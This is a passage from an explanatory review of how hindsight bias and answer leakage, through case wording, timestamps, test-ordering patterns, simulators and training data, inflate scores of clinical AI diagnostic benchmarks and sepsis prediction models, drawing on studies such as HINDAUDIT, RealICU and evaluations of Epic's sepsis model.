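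A scoring guide can have the same fault. Someone who writes the guide for the noon visit knowing about the perforation might reserve full marks for naming appendicitis first and ordering a scan immediately. A system that advised the woman to go home and return if the pain moved would then score worse than one that recommended a CT scan for every stomach ache, even though the advice to go home may have been reasonable. If every case in the test ends badly, the score will not account for the unnecessary scans the second system would order for other patients.

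Hindsight can also distort the judgment of whether a doctor missed a diagnosis. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out that reviewers decide this in retrospect, when they know more about the correct diagnosis than the doctor did. The effect could be large, since in the Dutch study 56% of doctors who knew that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly rated the care inadequate, compared with 16% of those who weren't told the outcome. If researchers use such judgments to count how many mistakes an AI system would have prevented, they will credit it with correcting some doctors who did nothing wrong.

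### Using hindsight on purpose

Some researchers argue that reviewers should know how a case ended. In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test from 94 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. At each point in a stay, the model sees only the data recorded so far and has to judge whether the patient is improving, name the urgent problems and recommend actions. Senior intensive care physicians wrote the correct answers after reading the record of the whole stay, and listed actions that would be dangerous at each point.

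The test has this design because the hospital's doctors acted on incomplete information, so treating their actions as correct rewards models for imitating them. The reviewing physicians rated 2,196 of those actions and considered 72.45% best practice, 22.36% acceptable and 5.19% potentially harmful.

The argument for judging answers by later findings is convincing for questions of fact. If a blood culture shows on Thursday that a patient already had an infection on Tuesday, the correct diagnosis for Tuesday should include the infection. The argument is weaker for recommended actions. A treatment that turned out to be unnecessary may have been the best choice given what was known on Tuesday, and a model that recommends it has not necessarily reasoned badly.

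Shen and colleagues report high agreement between the physicians, from 0.826 for recommended actions to 0.985 for the patient's status. But these physicians all knew how the stay ended, so they could agree and still share the same bias. The researchers also had an LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read whole stays and label 11,862 points in time. Its labels closely matched the physicians', with an F1 of at least 0.895 on every task, so it probably reproduced any hindsight bias in the physicians' labels.

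In the test's most alarming result, 47.3% of the actions that GPT-5.4 recommended with one type of memory system matched an entry on the physicians' list of dangerous actions. Many of these may have been plainly unsafe at the time, but others may have looked reasonable until later results came in, and the score counts both kinds the same. It would also be wrong to compare 47.3% with the 5.19% for the hospital's own doctors, because the physicians drew up the list separately from their ratings of what the doctors did.

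### Ignoring the ending or hiding it

Hindsight bias can persist even when people are asked to ignore the outcome, which is the simplest remedy. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still overestimated how much they would have foreseen, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a newer, more encouraging experiment. Participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85% at first. When the researchers then asked them to judge it as if they did not know it, the average fell to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. People can evidently correct a number when asked. However, participants who have to give the same estimate twice may guess that the second should be lower, and recalling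 which findings would have seemed important is probably harder than correcting a number.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is more reliable. In the Dutch study, doctors who weren't told the outcome rated the abdominal pain care about the same as those told it was good, so blinding would have avoided the 40-point drop caused by learning of the perforated appendix. In the chest pain case, it would also have kept reviewers from excusing poor care because of a lucky outcome.

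Blinding reviewers to the outcome is harder with a hospital file than with a written vignette, because someone has to cut the file off at the moment of the decision and remove the discharge summary, the billing codes and every later result. Even then, reviewers may guess that something went wrong because the hospital chose the case for review. Plaum and colleagues recommend reviewing cases regardless of outcome, which would make that guess less reliable. A blinded reviewer may also read a history written after the diagnosis was known, a problem that Zhu and colleagues found in the wording of test cases.

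Blinded reviewers should also not decide what disease the patient had, because that judgement should use all the evidence. A careful test therefore needs one group to read the whole file and settle the diagnosis, and a separate group to read the shortened file and judge the decisions.

### When the outcome is evidence

A possible objection to blinding is that an outcome can be evidence about the decision. Suppose that doctors send home 100 patients with abdominal pain, 20 after a careless examination and 80 after a careful one, and that 30% of the first group and 10% of the second come to harm. That makes 6 harmed patients in the first group and 8 in the second. If a reviewer knows only that a patient came to harm, the chance that the examination was careless is 6 in 14, or 43%, compared with 20% for all 100 patients, so the reviewer would be right to look harder at that case.

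This reasoning works because the reviewer cannot see how careful the doctor was. In the experiments by Caplan and colleagues and by Plaum and colleagues, everyone who rated a case read the same account of the care, so they could learn little more about the care from the outcome.

An ending could still teach reviewers how dangerous a set of symptoms is. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who knows of four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. Learning of another Gurkha victory should raise the judge's estimate above 50%, and a simple count would make it three in five, or 60%. But one more case should matter much less to someone with experience. If a doctor has seen 100 similar patients and 15 did badly, another bad outcome raises the rate from 15% to 15.8%. The Dutch doctors' average estimate for abdominal pain was 14.9% without an ending and 32.4% with a bad one, a difference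 far too large for one extra case to explain.

The objection is stronger with real files, because notes leave so much out. A perforated appendix on Wednesday might suggest that the woman's abdomen was already tender at noon on Monday and that the doctor missed it or didn't write it down. A hospital investigating the doctor could reasonably pursue that, but a researcher scoring an AI system should not, because the system had only the file, which did not record any tenderness.

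### Choosing evidence before and after seeing it

An AI model can also gain an advantage from seeing a completed case, even if it isn't shown the diagnosis. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measured this by having the same model choose evidence in two ways. DeepSeek V3.2 was the main model.

In one condition, the model started with the opening description and requested one piece of information at a time. A program compared the wording of each request with the facts of the case and released at most one fact per request. In the other condition, the model read every fact in the case except the diagnosis and ranked the ones it considered most useful. A fresh run of the model then received only the opening description and the top-ranked facts, and made a diagnosis.

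| Evidence available | Accuracy when the model chose as it went | Accuracy when it chose from the completed case |
|---|---|---|
| Three requests, or the top three facts | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| Three requests, with the number of facts matched | 33.1% | 63.0% |
| Six requests, or the top six facts | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| Twelve requests, or the top twelve facts | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Part of the gap arose because many requests produced nothing new. About a quarter returned a fact the model already had, and 16% matched no fact in the case, so three requests yielded an average of 2.09 new facts. When the other condition received the same number of facts in each case (second row of the table), a gap of about 30 percentage points remained.

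The program's word matching was crude and might have rejected sensible requests, so Ling also let the model choose from a fixed menu of 103 questions and tests, without seeing the results. On the 120 cases in this comparison, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% both with and without the menu, so awkward wording doesn't explain the gap between that figure and the 75.0% reached when the model chose from the completed case.

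When the model had the wrong diagnosis, Ling gave it a fact it had failed to find, either the one it had ranked highest in hindsight or another from the same case. In a set of 33 cases, the top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than the other fact did.

These percentages don't estimate how the model would perform on ordinary patients. The 181 cases were vignettes and exam-style cases. Ling included only those that the model could solve when given the complete case, so the model's accuracy with all the facts was 100% by design.

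No one could close the gap completely, so it also isn't a measure of how badly the model asks questions. In the invented woman's case, a model that has read the whole file will rank the CT report first, since it describes a swollen appendix. A doctor at 22:00 can order the scan but doesn't know what it will show, and an equally sensible test might come back normal. Ling accepts that choosing from the completed case has this advantage and that some of the gap may be unavoidable. Even so, the result is a warning to anyone who tests a diagnostic system on facts that a reviewer or an LLM has picked from a finished record, because picking out the important facts is already much of the diagnostic work.

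### Early suspicions and final answers

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, compared how 21 LLMs perform early and late in a case. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken. They worked through 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each vignette, the models received information in stages and had to propose a differential diagnosis, then tests, a final diagnosis and treatment.

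According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to give an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper is slightly more cautious, describing the failure rate for differentials as "often exceeding 0.80". Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

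The scoring exaggerates a real contrast. A differential counted as a success only if it included every disease in the answer key and none of the wrong options, so a model that named four of five correct diseases failed. When the researchers analysed the proportion of correct answers instead, models scored about 21 percentage points higher on final diagnosis questions than on differential questions. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning settings where they could, which may have lowered scores. Some models may have scored higher because they had seen the vignettes, which are public, in training.

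Hindsight may also have affected the answer key. People who write teaching cases already know the diagnosis when they decide which diseases a reader should suspect at the start. If a model proposes a different disease early on, its reasoning may be poor, or the disease may be a reasonable possibility that the writers left out because they knew it was not the answer. The study did not compare the models with doctors, so it cannot show how often a good clinician would have matched the key.

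### Models as reviewers

LLMs now review cases too, as Gemini did for RealICU, so it matters whether they share people's biases. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's judgement changes when it is shown a patient's future data. Ling cites it alongside Fischhoff's experiment as evidence that such information can alter later judgements.

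In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They included an earlier estimate in the prompt and varied it while keeping the patient's data the same. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 percentage points. Telling the model to put the evidence first and avoid anchoring on the earlier estimate did not make its updating reliable.

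This is anchoring, the influence of a number seen earlier, and it differs from hindsight bias because the earlier estimate was not an outcome. Larger models may also behave differently. But if an irrelevant number can shift a model's answer this far, a researcher should not assume that an LLM reviewer will ignore a final diagnosis in its prompt just because it is instructed to.

LLM reviewers are at least easy to blind. A researcher can give a fresh copy of the model the file as it stood at noon on Monday, and unless the case was in its training data, the model has not seen the outcome. The researcher can also repeat the anaesthetists' experiment by asking the model to rate the same care with a good outcome, a bad outcome and no outcome stated. If the ratings change with the outcome, the model is unsuitable for judging decisions from a complete record.

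## How the answer leaks into the case

To test an AI system fairly on the invented woman with appendicitis, a researcher might delete everything in her file dated after 22:00 on Monday. That removes the CT report and the surgeon's findings, but it doesn't help with the account of Monday's symptoms that a junior doctor wrote on Thursday. Leakage is information that reaches the tested system but would not have been available at the moment of decision, and a description of Monday's symptoms can contain it if it was written later.

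### Six routes

| Route | Example from the invented woman's case | Would deleting "appendicitis" stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text names the diagnosis | "Woman of 29 with appendicitis, one day of pain" | Yes |
| The text mentions later events | "Received antibiotics before her operation" | No |
| Someone who knew the answer chose or worded the symptoms | The pain moves to the lower right, but the shellfish and the late period are gone | No |
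| The doctors' own orders act as clues | The file contains an abdominal CT scan | No |
| A simulator hints at the answer | Its invented ultrasound shows a swollen appendix | Only if the simulator uses the word |
| The model saw the record in training | Its training text included a published report of her case | No |

Mentions of treatment are probably most revealing for rare diseases, which may be treated with a drug that few other patients take. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Yang, Liu and colleagues, which showed that LLMs infer rare diseases from treatment clues in clinical narratives. Common diseases have such clues too. Zhu and colleagues found a procedure listed in 42% to 47% of the discharge histories they examined.

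Doctors' orders are less clear-cut, because an order enters the file as soon as someone places it. A system giving a second opinion on a patient whose doctor has already requested a CT scan may fairly use that request. But if the system is meant to suspect appendicitis before the doctor does, the request gives away part of the answer.

### When an event happened and when it reached the file

A cut-off works only if the times in the file are right, and one event can have several. The patient's temperature rises, a nurse charts it later, and the system files the entry later still.

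MIMIC-IV keeps two of these times for many entries. The chart time is meant to show when staff made the observation, and the store time shows when the entry went into the system. According to MIMIC's documentation page *Time types*, chart times date back to paper charts that divided the day into hourly blocks. Staff still often chart a 04:23 measurement as 04:00, and someone must validate each observation before the system stores it. Other columns hold only a date, and MIMIC's *Core concepts* warns that the 00:00:00 shown in these entries does not mean midnight. A program that reads the zeros as midnight will release an afternoon result at the start of the day, perhaps before the patient arrived.

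The same result can also appear in two places. MIMIC's *The chartevents table* explains that the hospital's software copies laboratory values into the bedside chart so that staff can see them. A researcher who hides the laboratory table until the agent asks for a test must also hide the copies.

Reports and notes are harder to date than numbers. Suppose the invented woman's CT scan took place at 01:05, the radiologist finished the report at 01:50, and a senior colleague added the word "perforation" at 08:10. A replay that releases the final text at 01:05 gives the agent the findings 45 minutes early and the correction seven hours early. Notes can also have earlier timestamps than the tests they cite. Relias Media's article on malpractice claims, *What if It's the EP's Word Against an EMR Timestamp?*, describes an emergency physician's note from 00:30 that reports a heart attack on an ECG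 with a completion time of 00:45. If that file were replayed in time order, the agent would read the conclusion before the test.

### Four versions of the same patient

HINDAUDIT, an audit Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure how much of the answer gets into archived cases and by which route. They started with 264,058 emergency or urgent admissions in MIMIC-IV and excluded injuries, mental disorders, transfers and patients whose diagnosis seemed to be known before admission. They kept one admission per patient and only the 50 most common diagnosis groups, with at most 600 admissions in each, which left 27,489 admissions.

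For 1,053 of the test patients, four LLMs read four versions of the same case, one at a time, and ranked the 50 groups for each version. The table gives the share of cases in which the models' first choice was right.

| Version | What the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | Sex and chief complaint | 25.2% |
| Arrival information | Sex, triage record, allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% |
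| Benchmark-style summary | An LLM's account of the patient before arrival, written from the hospital record | 39.7% |
| Discharge history | The discharge summary up to the physical examination | 45.3% |

The LLM wrote the summaries under the instructions that Qiu and colleagues wrote for DiagGym's cases, which were to use only information from before the patient reached hospital, leave out tests and treatments, and avoid implying a diagnosis. A second check then removed the 34.6% of summaries that stated the diagnosis outright. The summaries in the table had passed that check and still raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points over the arrival information, compared with 19.8 points for the discharge histories.

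The researchers ran everything on their own server to protect the records, so the four models were all small open ones from 2024: Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Their accuracy doesn't show what current models can do. The relevant result is the difference between versions, which appeared in every model. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers added later, had the largest gaps, at 16.7 and 22.1 points. A simple text classifier, which weighs words and does no medical reasoning, had gaps of 14.9 and 21.9 points.

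The summaries and discharge histories may improve accuracy because LLMs process narrative better than a list of triage entries, rather than because they leak the answer. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had the same LLM rewrite the arrival information as a narrative, which raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Changing the wording of the prompt had a larger effect, reducing the advantage of the summaries to 10.0 points and that of the discharge histories to 7.1. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

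The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance. They had set out to show that simulators leak, and turned to the case text after those tests failed. They then wrote down a rule that, in a repeat, both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least 5 points. In 1,091 other patients, the gaps met this rule, at 11.1 and 18.1 points. The repeat makes a chance result unlikely, but these patients came from the same hospital and selection process, so it doesn't show that other hospitals' records would give the same result.

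### What deleting the diagnosis's name achieves

Benchmark builders usually guard against leakage by searching for the name of the disease. Hager and colleagues blanked out the name, and Qiu and colleagues rejected summaries that contained it. Such filters often miss even the words they are meant to catch. Of the summaries that passed Zhu and colleagues' check, 46.9% still contained a word from a list of diagnosis terms.

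When the researchers deleted these terms from every version of every case, accuracy on each version fell by about 3 to 5 points, but the gaps between versions barely changed. The summaries' advantage went from 14.2 to 14.8 points, and the discharge histories' advantage went from 19.8 to 20.3.

So the extra information came from elsewhere. The researchers looked at which words their text classifier relied on most. These included "melena", the medical term for black, tarry stools, for bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" for a blocked bowel, since patients with a blockage often stop passing gas. The list of names also missed abbreviations such as "dvt", for a clot in a deep vein. When the researchers deleted all the diagnosis terms at once, along with words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and past history, the classifier scored 49.9%. With only the chief complaint, it scored 35.8%.

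The summaries helped most with diagnoses that doctors usually confirm by a scan or a procedure, adding 48 points for a blocked bowel, 45 for an abdominal hernia and 34 for a stroke caused by a blocked artery. They didn't help with headache, nausea or unexplained chest pain, where the diagnosis is simply the patient's complaint and extra detail can only distract.

Replacing a diagnosis with a blank can even create a clue. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder, the text classifier's accuracy on the summaries rose to 52.5%, from 49.1% with the terms left in. Deleting the terms gave 49.5%. This is probably because the number and position of the blanks show how often and where the writer named the disease. The choice of method made little difference to the results of the two LLMs they checked, which is somewhat reassuring about the underscores Hager and colleagues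 used, although Hager and colleagues tested different models.

### How much of the gap is hindsight

Hindsight may inflate a score by less than the 14 points, because a doctor may have learned some of the extra details in a summary, like the invented 68-year-old woman's black, tarry stools, at the bedside.

Let S be a model's accuracy with the summary and T its accuracy with the arrival information. Let N be its accuracy with a note that the doctor wrote after talking to the patient but before any results came back. Then:

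S − T = (S − N) + (N − T)

The 14-point gap in accuracy combines the effect of hindsight with the value of taking a history, and the audit measured only the total. If a good bedside note would have given the models an accuracy of 35%, hindsight would account for about 5 of the points and history-taking for the other 9 or so. MIMIC-IV lacks such notes, so nobody can use it to work out the actual split, and Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on hindsight.

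The true figure may be well below the bound. Adding the triage measurements and past illnesses to the chief complaint raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the models were starting from little more than a few words. Almost any conversation with the patient would have improved on that. However, the comparison would miss any hindsight in the past illnesses and family history, because the arrival version took those from the discharge summary too. This effect is probably minor, since those sections barely changed the models' accuracy.

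To settle the question, researchers would need patients who have both a discharge summary and an admission note written at the time. They could then give a model each account of the same patient and measure S − N directly. ER-Reason, the benchmark by Mehandru and colleagues, draws on a hospital whose files include emergency physicians' notes, so suitable records exist. But a note that a doctor opened at 22:00 and finished at 02:00 may already reflect the scan, so the comparison would need the text as it stood before the results arrived.

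### Agents that can order tests

Leaked hints might matter less if the agent can gather its own evidence. Zhu and colleagues gave the same 1,053 cases to six agents built on open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each agent could make up to eight requests for blood tests, a urine test, the first scan or the admission examination, and it received the patient's real results.

The agents averaged 30.7% when they started from the arrival information, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history. The gains of 7.2 and 12.5 points over the arrival information are smaller than those for models that only read the text, so the real results compensated for part of what the arrival information lacked.

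When a benchmark opens with a revealing summary, choosing tests well may also add little to a model's score, even though a replay on request is supposed to assess that skill. In the two experiments, Phi-4 scored 26.7% from the arrival information alone and 35.6% when it could also order tests. From the summary, it scored 41.9% without tests and 40.5% with them. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the other four models in both experiments show a similar pattern. All four did better with tests when they started from the arrival information, but only one did when it started from the summary, and by just 1.2 points.

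The ranking of the agents hardly changed. Only Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model swapped places, and by small margins. Zhu and colleagues had decided beforehand to extend the study only if at least one pair of agents swapped places by 3 points or more in both versions, and none did. A leaky benchmark may thus correctly show a hospital which of two models is better, but it will overstate how often that model will be right at the bedside. The six agents differed a lot in ability, however, and it is unclear whether the order would hold among models of similar strength.

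### Simulators that know the diagnosis

Simulators that make up missing test results usually have access to the final diagnosis. This seems like the most obvious way for the answer to leak into the case, and Zhu and colleagues looked for it.

The researchers ran five simulators, including DiagGym and several general LLMs with instructions modelled on SDBench's Gatekeeper. Each simulator produced laboratory results from up to three kinds of input: the discharge history with the diagnosis, the history without it, and only the patient's sex and complaint. To measure how strongly these results pointed to the right disease, the researchers trained statistical models on real laboratory results and applied them to the simulated ones. For each set of results, a model gives a probability for each of the 50 groups.

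For each test, they wrote down in advance what would count as leakage. None of the five tests of simulators met its rule. Telling a simulator the diagnosis raised the judges' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and the made-up results were always less revealing than the patients' real ones. The researchers measured how much of the real signal survived:

retention = (p_sim − 0.02) / (p_real − 0.02)

Here p_real is the average probability that a judge assigns to the correct group after reading real results, p_sim is the same for simulated results, and 0.02 is the probability of guessing correctly among 50 groups. If p_real were 0.12 and p_sim were 0.05, the simulator would keep 30% of the signal. Given the full history and diagnosis, the general LLMs kept 16% to 32% with the main judge and 43% to 62% with a more flexible one. DiagGym, which was trained on real records, kept 72% and 76%, respectively.

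Giving the simulators the diagnosis may have made so little difference because the discharge history already revealed most of it. A text classifier that read only that history picked the right group in 55.9% of cases, while a judge that read all the patient's real examination results did so in 40.0%. Results simulated from the history pointed to the disease slightly more than results simulated from the complaint alone.

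It is less clear whether any of this affects an agent's score. In the planned test, a 14-billion-parameter agent diagnosed 20.7% of cases correctly with real laboratory results, 19.3% with simulated ones and 19.6% with none. Laboratory results made so little difference to the agent's accuracy that the test couldn't show whether simulated ones would mislead an agent that relied on them.

The researchers then looked at 175 cases from eight groups of conditions, such as kidney failure and urinary infections, for which blood and urine tests usually settle the diagnosis. In these cases, a larger agent did use the test results. When the simulator had the full history and the diagnosis, the agent listed the correct group among its top five 9.1 percentage points more often than when the simulator had only the complaint, and 8.0 points more often than when the agent received the patients' real results.

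That is odd, because the judges found the simulated results less informative. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simulator made patients too typical. Some real patients have a normal value where their disease usually causes an abnormal one. The simulator turned 61% of such values abnormal when its input included the history and diagnosis, compared with 39% when it had only the complaint. An agent that looks for one or two telltale values would benefit from this, even if the other values were unrealistic.

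This is a hypothesis from a small group of cases that the researchers picked after the main test had failed, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. It is the only sign in the audit that a simulator can raise a score above what real results would give. The audit did not cover commercial models, such as the one behind SDBench's Gatekeeper, or simulated scans and biopsy reports, where the simulator writes free text, which leaves more room for hints. Its finding that simulators don't leak the answer therefore does not extend to either.

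### What the timing of a blood test reveals

Even a file with no text contains traces of what the doctors thought. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much could be learned about a patient just from the fact that a laboratory test was ordered and when. They tried to predict from the records of 669,452 people treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 who would still be alive three years later.

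For 233 of 272 kinds of test, patients who had the test differed in survival from those who didn't, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. The tested patients usually did worse, but they did better for 22 of the tests, including cholesterol tests, which doctors tend to order at routine check-ups.

The researchers then compared how well each result's value and its timing predicted the outcome. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. Value or timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%).

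Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely take blood at 4 am from patients they aren't worried about, so the hour of the test reflects their concern. The time between tests shows a similar pattern. Among patients tested again in less than a day, 78.9% of those with a normal count survived, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

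Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models and old data, and predicted survival rather than a diagnosis. Some of the effect of the time of day may also be biological, since some laboratory values vary over the day. But any system that reads an archived case has access to the same clues. If the invented woman's file shows a blood count at 23:20 on a Monday and an abdominal scan less than two hours later, a system could guess that her doctors were worried about her abdomen without reading either result. Developers of newer models have begun to check for this. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, for example, includes control analyses that estimate how much of its model's performance comes from the pattern of testing.

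### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of this kind of leak comes from a model already in use that scores inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so the model alerts staff when a patient's risk is high. Epic, a US company that supplies hospitals with record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

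Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether a sepsis prediction model warned doctors of anything they didn't already suspect. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They counted four actions as signs that staff suspected sepsis: giving antibiotics, giving fluids, taking a blood culture and measuring lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff took at least one of these actions before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

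The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
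| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff acted, Epic's sepsis model did no better than chance. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had started treatment. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. An Epic spokesperson replied that other organizations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

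Part of the fall occurs simply because the file contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so perhaps three fifths of that fall came from the early cut-off and the rest from losing the clues in doctors' orders. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) also evaluated this version, on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

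These results are now mainly of historical interest, although more than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed this version through 227,091 visits in four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and only slightly lower, 0.80 to 0.90, for those made before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. In the cases the model caught, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the staff, depending on the health system.

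Staff in that study could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the alerts. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it. This did not fall when the researchers excluded predictions made after blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. A separate measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off, so the mix of patients had probably changed as well. The second version appears to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the first, but it may still depend on them to some extent.

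Doctors' influence is hard to remove entirely, because their decisions also help define the outcome. The definition in these newer studies, Sepsis-3, counts an infection as suspected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as healthy. The definition can also put the start of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 time. A model can therefore flag sepsis several hours before its official start and still be later than a good doctor.

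Measured accuracy also depends on which predictions are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the second version in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. They got an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as most studies do, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

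### Cases the model has already seen

Finally, the answer can leak through training data, even when the case file doesn't reveal it. If the patient's story was in a model's training data, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. Published case reports carry the greatest risk, because developers often train on journal articles. MIMIC-IV's access rules should keep its records out of most general training data, but researchers deliberately train some models on them.

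A common check is to compare a model's performance on older and newer cases, since a model that relies on memory should do worse on cases published after its training ended. *DiagnosisArena* (2025), a diagnostic benchmark, includes this check by year of publication and reports little sign of memorization overall. One model, Baichuan-M1, did slightly worse on cases from 2024, which may mean it had seen some of the earlier ones. In Microsoft's SDBench, the AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 most recent cases than on the full set, which is the opposite of what memorization would produce. But newer cases may be easier or harder than older ones, so similar scores on both are weak evidence that a model has memorized nothing.

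Researchers can also test on material from other sources. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) tests whether LLMs can judge the seriousness of errors that the researchers inserted into chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, a related database. It argues that training on the original reports would not reveal which errors had been inserted or how much they mattered. That is plausible for this task, but the argument would not work for a diagnostic test, where the original record contains the answer. The researchers also checked their results on a second set of reports from an unrelated collection. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with DiagGym, which was trained on MIMIC-IV. It retained 70% of the real signal on 225 cases that its makers had kept out of training, compared with 72% on cases that might have been in its training data.

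Leakage from training can also happen within a single study, when the same patient appears in both the training and test data. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) used 21 recordings from 19 patients to study how well LLMs can measure shared decision-making in children's consultations. The researchers gave the model worked examples that excluded the recording under test, but in three of the 21 cases the examples included another recording of the same patient. In three of 19 rounds of testing, labelled examples from the test patient had also influenced the predictions used to train a second model. The researchers removed the affected results and point out that such faults are easy to miss, because the final prediction for each patient can appear to keep training and test patients separate even when an earlier step did not.

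## Missing findings and missing patients

Researchers can delete a leaked clue from a file, but they can't restore a finding that was never recorded. For example, the summary of the invented woman's stay leaves out her late period. A researcher who turns the summary into a table with a column for each symptom would usually enter "no" for the missing one. *Prevalence and Risk Factors for Opioid-Induced Constipation*, a study of older US veterans, treats all missing clinical information except laboratory tests this way and describes this as a common assumption.

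### Three meanings of an empty cell

The cell could be empty because her period was on time, because nobody asked about it, or because she said it was late and nobody wrote that down. Suppose that at 22:00 on Monday, before the pregnancy test, a doctor who knows nothing about her periods puts the chance of an ectopic pregnancy at 10%. Suppose also that 75% of women with an ectopic pregnancy have a late period, compared with 15% of other women with similar pain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives three different answers:

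| Why the cell is empty | Chance of an ectopic pregnancy |
|---|---|
| Her period was on time | 0.10 × 0.25 ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.85) = 3% |
| Nobody asked | 10%, as before |
| It was late, but nobody wrote that down | 0.10 × 0.75 ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 36% |

A program that reads every blank as "no" will use 3% in all three situations. For the invented woman the right figure is 36%, which would put ectopic pregnancy at or near the top of the list. Food poisoning also drops, because the summary omits the shellfish and the sick flatmate. Since each false "no" makes a rival diagnosis less likely, appendicitis rises without any new evidence for it.

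Knowing what doctors usually write down helps a little in interpreting a blank. Blok, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *What is important to the GP in recognizing acute appendicitis in children*, asked 22 Dutch family doctors what a colleague should ask, check and write down when a child might have appendicitis. The doctors agreed on 66 items, but thought only 20 needed an entry if the finding was negative. They wanted fever recorded whether or not the child had it, but for vomiting and an abnormal menstrual cycle, they agreed only that a doctor should record them when present. If all doctors worked this way, a blank for vomiting would usually mean "no" and a blank for fever would mean that nobody asked. In practice, doctors are less consistent. All 22 thought a doctor should record where the child was tender, but in an earlier study of Dutch children with acute abdominal pain, only 55% of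 records mentioned tenderness.

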